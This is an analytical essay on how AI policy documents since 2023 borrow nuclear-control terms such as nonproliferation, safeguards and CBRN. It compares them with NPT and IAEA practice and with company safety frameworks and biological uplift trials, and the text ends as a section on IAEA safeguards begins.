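# Nuclear-derived vocabulary in AI policy documents since 2023

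## How nuclear controls work, and which AI documents use their language

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written rules for advanced AI using words that most readers know from the control of nuclear weapons. The clearest cases are "nonproliferation" (stopping a weapon from spreading to those who lack it), "safeguards" and "verification". The rules also use "red lines", "tripwires", "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards) and "secure enclave" (an isolated part of a computer chip). These words appear in summit declarations, executive orders, statutes and the safety policies that companies publish about their own models.

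Some people in AI policy have drawn the nuclear comparison explicitly. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating technology. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, starts from that testimony. Also in May 2023, OpenAI's founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Borrowing a word is much easier than building an agency, however, and whether AI documents borrowed more than the words depends on what those words meant in nuclear practice.

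### From government monopoly to licensed reactors

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman read reporters a statement he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. The three leaders acknowledged that no nation could keep the bomb to itself and that industrial and military uses of atomic energy require largely the same methods (Truman Library, 1945). They therefore agreed to share basic science with any nation that did the same, but to withhold practical industrial know-how until someone devised "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards acceptable to all nations".

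The declaration already uses "safeguards" in its nuclear sense. The leaders wanted a United Nations commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" to give states that kept their promises some protection against states that broke them. They said no such system could by itself provide a guarantee against a nation "bent on aggression". The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) presents the declaration as the first of many efforts to control the bomb. It argues that the overlap between civilian and military methods left political bargains, rather than secrecy, as the only workable barrier.

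The first attempt at such a bargain, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it to the UN in 1946, and it would have given an international body a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused. One explanation in Hatz's review is that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in 1949.

In the United States, meanwhile, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all plants that made fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also owned the material itself, even when a private laboratory had lawfully made it, but it had to compensate the laboratory. It could distribute material for research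 or medicine, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. Companies could run the government's plants as contractors if they accepted frequent inspection. Raw uranium and thorium were controlled less strictly, but private owners needed a licence to transfer or export what they had mined.

Congress also controlled information by creating a legal category called "Restricted Data", which carried the Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy into peacetime law, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the official history of the US nuclear regulator, Walker and Wellock (2010) call the result "a virtual Government monopoly".

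The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. According to Walker and Wellock, Washington changed its mind less because it needed electricity than because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, was already warning of a "nuclear power race" in 1953. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and operate reactors under licences that ran for up to forty years. Licence holders had to meet safety standards and give the Commission technical information on request. The government kept title to all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, so reactor operators in effect borrowed their fuel. In 1964, Congress repealed its finding that the government had to hold title, according to the notes to the statute on GovInfo, the federal publishing site. The current U.S. Code (2023) provides for government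 control of the material "whether owned by the Government or others".

"State control", which people often treat as the defining feature of nuclear governance, has meant different things in one country within twenty years. At first the state owned the plants and the material. Then it licensed the plants but still owned the material, and after 1964 private firms could own both under supervision. Anyone who argues for or against AI following the nuclear model of state control ought to specify which of these arrangements they mean.

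In 1954 Congress told a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge the three jobs incompatible, and think the Commission gradually lost credibility on safety because it gave priority to weapons and promotion. Its licensing staff could not write universal standards for reactors that nobody had yet run for long, so they judged each application on its own. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" of safety, and it needed a second approval before it loaded fuel.

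### The bargain of 1968

International nuclear controls grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The IAEA followed in 1957. Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to legitimise a risky technology and draw public attention away from its military side. Since its founding, the IAEA has helped states use nuclear technology and checked that they use it peacefully.

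The treaty most people mean by "nonproliferation" came later. States signed it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

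The nuclear-weapon states promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other states promised not to make or acquire them, and agreed to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return, they kept an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV and a share in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but sets no deadline. No party may supply nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely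 in 1995.

"Nonproliferation" thus refers to one side of an exchange. A government that keeps advanced chips from foreign buyers and offers them nothing in return for their restraint may be acting sensibly, but it has adopted the refusal to supply without the rest of the bargain.

The bargain has limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than almost anyone expected. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s; today nine states have nuclear weapons. Writing in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, attributes most of this success to things other than the treaty text. He thinks that in its early years the treaty was about as much of an obstacle as a white picket fence. India's 1974 test led exporters to list the items they would sell only under safeguards. Alliances protected many states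 that had no bomb of their own, and the threat of sanctions or force made cheating riskier. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these.

The NPT, which some AI writers hold up as a model, has done worse on disarmament. The nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but the number deployed and ready for use rose during 2025, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, according to the news agency Pressenza. In May, the NPT's members ended their review conference without an agreed document for the third time running. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock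 to disputes over Iran. The United States insisted on wording that singled Iran out, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

### Two kinds of nuclear checking

The IAEA works through three kinds of agreement with individual states. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in May 2023. These give the agency the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the country. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, checking above all whether enough is missing to make a bomb. The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the agency picks from a list of facilities the state has offered. India,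 Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that allow inspection only of specified items.

One weakness of a comprehensive agreement is that it depends heavily on what the state declares. This became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By the IAEA's count for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force, as the EU's diplomatic service noted in a statement to the agency's board (EEAS, 2026).

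These inspections do not affect how many warheads the United States or Russia keeps. The two rivals have made separate treaties about that and checked on each other. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish the two systems as verification within a state and verification between states, and complain that AI writers "appear to flow freely between both". The complaint is fair because the systems differ in nearly everything a designer would need to know.

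Within a state, a standing international agency monitors civilian nuclear material and tries to detect any diversion to weapons in time for others to react. Between states, the parties negotiate a limit, on missiles or tests for instance, and then judge each other's compliance. This second kind of checking has no standard form. The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet missiles, gave inspectors very intrusive access, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of remote sensors. Technology has limited inspectors in both systems, but Panda and McKeon think politics has been the larger obstacle.

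For AI, the first system resembles an outside body checking how a company's data centre uses its chips. The second resembles the United States and China agreeing to limit the training of very large models, with each looking for signs that the other is cheating. A method that works when the operator cooperates with a neutral inspector may be useless when the inspector is a rival's intelligence service. An "IAEA for AI" that copied the real IAEA's terms might also fail to restrain the leading AI powers, because the United States and China are among the five states that choose which facilities to offer for inspection.

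### The AI documents

The AI texts that use this vocabulary differ in legal force. A summit declaration is a political statement, and nobody can sue a government for ignoring it. An executive order directs US federal agencies, sometimes with consequences for companies, and the next president can revoke it. Statutes bind the companies they cover, but a bill binds no one until a legislature passes it and, in US states, the governor signs it or lets it become law. Regulations are detailed rules that an agency issues under a statute. Safety frameworks link dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to the protections the developer will apply. Developers write these frameworks and can change them, although California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

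The series begins in July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The companies promised, among other things, to test whether their models could make it easier to develop weapons (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

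Three years later, the US government was still relying on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a sharp turn for an administration that had favoured a lighter touch. However, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the framework for frontier models as voluntary, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) adds that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. An official later said the administration had completed the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official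 says*). When the White House unveiled an order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

| Date | Document | Kind | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US voluntary commitments | Company pledge | Never binding |
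| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety framework | Company policy; Anthropic has rewritten it several times |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe AI | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | Not binding |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety framework | Company policy; OpenAI replaced the first version in April 2025 |
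| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Summit declaration and company pledge | Not binding |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Statute | Binding; its duties start in stages |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Bill | The governor vetoed it |
| January 2025 | US AI Diffusion rule, on exports of chips and model weights | Regulation | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, before most duties began |
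| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Code | Voluntary; signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Statute | Binding since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Statute | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | US order on frontier models and cybersecurity | Executive order | Voluntary for developers |
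| September 2026 | US order on "super intelligence", with an accord | Executive order and company pledge | Directs agencies; companies cooperate by agreement |

Two of the federal documents covered here, the 2023 order and the Diffusion rule, put new legal duties on companies. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Neither document is still in force, and the remaining binding texts are from the European Union, California and New York. Later documents can keep using a term even after the legal duty attached to it has lapsed.

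### From borrowed word to borrowed institution

Borrowing from nuclear practice comes in degrees, and it helps to have names for three of them.

A borrowed word is a nuclear term used as a label, without the rules that accompany it in nuclear control. "Safeguards", as applied to the 2023 commitments, is probably an example. The Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) says the companies agreed to "AI safeguards". Some of the commitments call for outside oversight, but they don't specify who will audit the companies or hold them accountable. In the IAEA's system, an agreement settles those points first.

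A drafter who borrows a rule takes over a definition, a threshold or a procedure. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz discusses, would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that do not join. The last condition closely follows the NPT's rule for exporters. O'Keefe also kept a version of the promise to share, which most borrowers leave out.

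A borrowed institution is a body, or a division of powers between state and industry, modelled on a nuclear one. The "IAEA for superintelligence" that OpenAI's founders suggested would be an example if it were built. In Asterisk, Robichaud doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. He argues that inspectors can do their work because people broadly agree on what a safe civilian reactor is and which activities lead towards a bomb, and that there is no such agreement about AI. Röhrlich would object that the line between civilian and weapons work was never so clear, since most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. Her history corrects him only in part, because inspectors could still weigh a stock of enriched uranium while states quarrelled over its purpose.

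Hatz finds that nuclear comparisons are often useful even when no rules are transferred, because they give analysts a vocabulary for strategic problems and show which policies would fail for AI. A higher place on this scale is therefore not a better one. Borrowed words become a problem when readers assume that there is an inspectorate to enforce them.

The scale also assumes that the term was originally nuclear, which is doubtful for several of these terms. "Safeguard" was an ordinary English word for centuries before 1945, so the companies' use of it in 2023 may not derive from the IAEA's. "Secure enclave" comes from chip design. CBRN is a military and civil-defence grouping in which nuclear weapons are one of four hazards. Procedures that resemble nuclear controls can also have other origins. Hatz traces the EU AI Act's approach to product-safety law, although its risk categories and conformity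 checks might remind a reader of reactor licensing. It is therefore necessary to establish where the drafters got each term before asking what else they borrowed with it.

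## CBRN as a test for AI models

Soldiers and emergency planners use "CBRN" to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards because people need similar protection against them. AI documents use the acronym when discussing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The four hazards have much less in common for that purpose. Most of the testing that companies do under the CBRN heading is about biology, although the acronym looks the most nuclear of the terms that AI documents share with nuclear governance.

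### From ABC to CBRNE

In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons fell outside its mandate. Its answer, quoted in Enemark's *Farewell to WMD* (2011), was the first definition of "weapons of mass destruction": atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The definition included all four CBRN categories, grouped together because diplomats needed to separate them from conventional weapons. Enemark considers the grouping technically misleading and easy for politicians to exploit. He also observes that until about the 1991 Gulf War, people who used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" almost always meant nuclear weapons alone.

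Armed forces had a more practical reason to group the hazards. One sealed suit can protect a soldier against nerve agent, germs and radioactive dust, and a unit that has encountered any of them needs detectors and decontamination. The trade publication Domestic Preparedness records two military acronyms for the group, ABC ("atomic, biological, chemical") and NBC, which the US military used, with "nuclear" in place of "atomic". The "R" in CBRN came later, to cover radioactive material that an attacker spreads without a nuclear explosion.

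Al Mauroni, an American specialist in CBRN defence, thinks the change from NBC to CBRN altered the term's meaning. In *Homeland Insecurity* (Mauroni, 2010), he reserves "NBC weapons" for the products of state programmes, which spent millions on scientists and test sites to develop munitions with predictable effects. He uses "CBRN hazards" much more broadly, for any substance that could harm people through direct exposure, whether by accident or on purpose, even if it would not kill many. European planners also use the term broadly. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021) describes an emerging approach to CBRN security that deals with events "regardless of their origins", so a leak at a chemical plant can fall under the same plan as an attack.

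The "E" for explosives in "CBRNE" came from counterterrorism. According to Mauroni, American military police and emergency responders adopted the term in the late 1990s, after the bombings at Oklahoma City and Khobar Towers and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. He dislikes it because the people who used it worried far more about explosives than about the other four threats.

Mauroni mainly criticizes how the CBRN grouping was carried over from military to civilian use. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security more or less copied the military's concept of CBRN defence, and even recommended plastic sheets and duct tape for sealing homes. Troops facing an army with chemical weapons have reason to prepare like this every day, but an American household's chance of exposure on any given day was practically zero, and Mauroni thought the strategy unsustainable.

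AI documents have again changed the focus of the CBRN grouping, this time from people who might be exposed to a weapon to people who might build one. Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and which inspectors monitor. Building a biological weapon depends much more on knowledge and laboratory skill. Because a language model supplies information, it could help a good deal with a biological weapon but very little with a nuclear one.

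### Which hazards the laws and declarations name

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, included CBRN weapons in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the term as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The others were powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

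The instructions that followed were narrower than the definition. A section on "CBRN threats" specified "a particular focus on biological weapons". It called for the Department of Homeland Security to study misuse across all four hazards, but for the National Academies to study only biosecurity. Most of the rest of the section dealt with how companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA should screen their orders.

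The federal standards agency, NIST, followed the same pattern. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of the risks of generative AI, lists "CBRN Information or Capabilities" first of twelve risks and defines it as easier access to harmful information or design capabilities for all four kinds of weapon. The page of discussion that follows gives only chemical and biological examples. A later NIST draft on the misuse of foundation models again lists all four kinds, alongside cyberattacks and abusive imagery.

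Texts from 2025 kept all four CBRN categories. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its size (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) and its cause. One of the causes is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at 100 and named the same four types of weapon. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law.

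The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers "attacks or accidents", and its test is whether a model significantly lowers "barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increases the impact they could achieve. The inclusion of accidents fits the European civil-protection sense of CBRN, whereas the American laws mention only weapons. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses "CBRNE", the counterterrorism version of the term.

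| Text | Hazards it names | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | All four | Particular focus on biological weapons |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | All four | Includes help to non-state actors |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | None as weapons | Concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
| Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | None | Leaders' text |
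| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Chemical and biological | Concerns help to non-state actors |
| NIST generative AI profile (July 2024) | All four | Discusses only chemical and biological cases |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | All four | Includes accidents |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | All four, and explosives | Also has a separate passage on biosecurity |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | All four | Expert-level assistance |
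| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | All four | Creation or use of a weapon |

The most recent federal policy relies less on the acronym CBRN. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary review, uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates models before release under agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes those evaluations as focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list omits radiological and nuclear risks, though the Energy Department separately tests models for nuclear risks.

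### The missing "N" in the summit texts

The summit declarations do not mention nuclear weapons. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) expresses special concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" but mentions no weapons. Six months later at Seoul, leaders again named no weapons, but ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned of models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. Their statement, included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. It does not cite the NPT, but it refers to nuclear weapons indirectly, because Resolution 1540 also covers nuclear weapons in the hands of non-state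 actors.

The ministers may have left the NPT out of the Seoul statement because they were thinking about small groups using a chatbot and considered a home-made nuclear bomb too remote to mention. This explanation is simpler than a diplomatic concession to India and Israel, which joined the statement but do not belong to the NPT. Israel is also outside the biological convention, and the ministers named that one anyway, adding that each state should act "in accordance with" its own obligations. They could have handled the NPT in the same way.

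The G7, a smaller group, had already named all four CBRN hazards in its code of conduct for AI developers. It asked companies to consider how advanced AI could lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" (quoted from the copy at Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). A recital in the EU's AI Act has the same phrase, including the missing comma after "design". At least some of the CBRN language in AI law therefore came from other AI documents, and its drafters may never have consulted a nuclear text.

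The omission at Seoul matters to anyone who expects AI governance to follow the nuclear model, because the two conventions the ministers cited work very differently from the NPT and from each other. The chemical convention has its own inspectorate, while the biological convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. Biology is the hazard of most concern in AI documents, and AI rules modeled on the biological convention would prohibit certain things without providing inspectors to enforce the ban.

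*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats nuclear policy "for simplicity" as a proxy for chemical, biological and radiological weapons policy. One defence of this choice is that the paper is about military AI, and nuclear treaties offer the longest record of hostile superpowers checking on each other. For readers interested in biological misuse, though, both the proxy and the acronym CBRN make it easy to miss that nobody has managed to build an equivalent of IAEA inspections for biology.

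### What the companies test for

Developers used the term CBRN to define thresholds for their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in spring 2025, set two CBRN thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It reached the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already had experts. Each threshold corresponded to a set of protections that Anthropic calls an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company loosely modelled these levels and their numbering on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

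On 22 May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had done so. The protections included classifiers (separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers) and stronger security against theft of the model weights.

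Anthropic described these measures as aimed at CBRN weapons, but according to a footnote in the announcement, the deployment measures at first covered only biological weapons, which the company thought accounted for the vast majority of the risk. According to the model's technical report, Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relied on the Energy Department, which has the classified knowledge to judge the answers. So the best-known use of a CBRN threshold was in practice a decision about biological weapons. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, brought the wording closer to this practice by setting thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

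OpenAI had already narrowed its terms. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked CBRN as one category. In April 2025 the company replaced that category with "biological and chemical" capability and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. A model now counts as "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, and like Anthropic did so as a precaution.

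Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had a biosecurity category, with separate levels for helping amateurs and experts, and the 2025 revisions widened it to CBRN. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered chemical and biological risks alongside cybersecurity. xAI's framework of August 2025 used the older phrase "weapons of mass destruction", and its listed tests included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of exam questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The test has no nuclear questions, an example of the label no longer matching what developers measure.

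Unlike the acronym alone, these thresholds are rules, because a developer has to act when a model reaches one. Developers borrowed the term CBRN but wrote the rules themselves. Anthropic's use of an undergraduate degree as its dividing line, for example, does not come from nuclear practice. Two companies can test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

### Measuring uplift

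The companies want to measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. They want to know whether the model can replace training that a novice lacks, and whether it lets an expert do something that was previously out of reach. Uplift for experts is much harder to test because there are few experts and nobody has criteria for scoring work on a weapon that does not exist yet.

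The most direct method is to give two groups the same task and internet access, and to give one group the model as well, often with its protections switched off. Researchers cannot set the real task, so they use stand-ins such as a written plan, an exam or a harmless laboratory procedure, and the choice matters a great deal. In Anthropic's trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to its danger level to be one reason for caution.

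A larger trial tested hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices between June and August 2025 and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the group without. That is roughly four people against five, too small a difference to be meaningful. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with either a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

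The two results are consistent if, in 2025, models were already good at the parts of the work done on paper but beginners still failed in the laboratory. NIST wrote in 2024 that the effect of AI would depend on what the key barriers are and whether access to information is one of them. It also cited studies in which models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine. That finding is now out of date, and the laboratory trial is becoming so, since it used models from mid-2025 and today's are far more capable. Because so few people in either group finished, it would also have been hard to detect anything but a very large effect on completion.

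### The dispute over the focus on CBRN

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the focus on CBRN weapons is misplaced. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that debate about the dangers of foundation models has concentrated on hypothetical help with these weapons. They say this has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target selection and reconnaissance, where an error can kill civilians now. They also point out that commercial models contain personal data that a military or an adversary can exploit, and that existing protections do not reliably prevent this.

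Mauroni had made a version of this complaint about homeland security well before language models. Eleven of the fifteen scenarios that American officials used for planning were about CBRN, mostly with large quantities of military agents. Yet nearly all of the roughly 11,800 terrorist attacks officially recorded for 2008 were carried out with guns, bombs and other conventional means. He suspected that leaders had made terrorists more interested in CBRN weapons by repeatedly announcing their fear of them. AI companies that regularly publish their worries about their own models could be having the same effect.

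Defenders of the focus reply that severity justifies it. A deliberate pandemic could kill more people than all the conventional attacks of a decade, so even a small increase in its probability deserves expensive precautions. OpenAI makes this reasoning explicit in its framework, under which it tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI must add something to the existing risk) and either too fast or too permanent to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The test excludes most everyday harms by design, and the company would say that other policies deal with them.

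A policy document can include a CBRN category and still cover other harms. NIST's profile lists CBRN alongside biased outputs, privacy and environmental damage, and the 2023 executive order dealt at length with jobs, discrimination and consumer protection. The crowding-out that Khlaaf and her co-authors describe is easier to see in the safety frameworks, where a harm without a threshold is not tested for. Their objection about military use also holds even if CBRN gets priority because of its severity. The misuse thresholds are meant to catch users who put a model to a purpose its developer forbids. No CBRN test will flag an army that selects targets with a model under contract, however many people die, because the army is a customer.

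Severity also doesn't explain why companies test the hazards they do. If it did, nuclear weapons would come first, but OpenAI has moved them to its research list. Mauroni considered industrial chemicals the most likely means of CBRN terrorism, but they rarely kill on the scale the frameworks address. Biology gets most of the attention because the possible death toll is enormous and because knowledge, which a model can supply, is a large part of what an attacker lacks. Those are good reasons to test models on biology, but they give little support for putting biology and plutonium in the same category.

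## Two meanings of safeguards

When a developer thinks a model may have crossed a CBRN threshold, it adds safeguards. These are mostly protections that a company builds into its own product, whereas IAEA nuclear safeguards let outsiders check whether a state is cheating. The distinction is not strict, because nuclear officials have used the word in more than one sense and outsiders do test AI safeguards.

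### Where the word comes from

In ordinary legal English, a safeguard is any protection against a foreseeable harm or abuse. Human-rights lawyers use the word for procedures that limit a state's power over a person. In 1984, for example, the UN's Economic and Social Council approved "safeguards" for people facing the death penalty, including the right to appeal. In data-protection law, safeguards are duties on whoever holds the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company send personal data to a country whose laws the EU has not judged adequate if the company provides "appropriate safeguards", such as binding contract terms. American rules on health records require hospitals to maintain "administrative, physical, and technical safeguards".

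The nuclear sense goes back to the 1945 declaration by Truman, Attlee and King, but Americans soon used the word for protection against accidents as well. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee to judge whether proposed reactors were safe. Its successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, still advises the US nuclear regulator on safety. The regulator also counts a licence holder's own guards, fences and stocktaking as safeguards. An AI company that uses the word for its filters and locks is therefore fairly close to American domestic nuclear usage but far from the IAEA's.

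The wording of the AI documents suggests that the term came from neither. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and more have joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The word "safeguards" occurs only twice in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy texts (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In one place the companies promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. This phrase comes word for word from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) and uses "safeguards" as the health-records rules do, to mean an organisation's protection of confidential files it holds. The other passage lists "implemented safeguards" among the factors a company may use to define its risk thresholds. Elsewhere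 the commitments use "mitigations", a risk-management term not associated with inspectors.

Other AI texts use the same non-nuclear senses. President Biden's 2023 order called for "appropriate safeguards" against fraud, bias and invasions of privacy, and elsewhere used "technical safeguards" for the protections on a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, subject to "appropriate safeguards" for fundamental rights, the language of data-protection law. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains safeguards to the public as "the protections in place to make sure AI behaves as intended".

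The IAEA's sense is easier to find in arguments about whether AI needs its own agency. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) use the word in this sense, for inspections that check whether civilian material has gone to military programmes. They argue that such methods would fail for AI because a bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software with many uses. They would rather start from how the US Food and Drug Administration controls the release of medicines.

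### An IAEA safeguards cycle

The IAEA defines safeguards in its overview as activities by which it "can verify that a State is living up to its international commitments". The procedure comes from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. A state with a single fuel factory would go through it roughly as follows.

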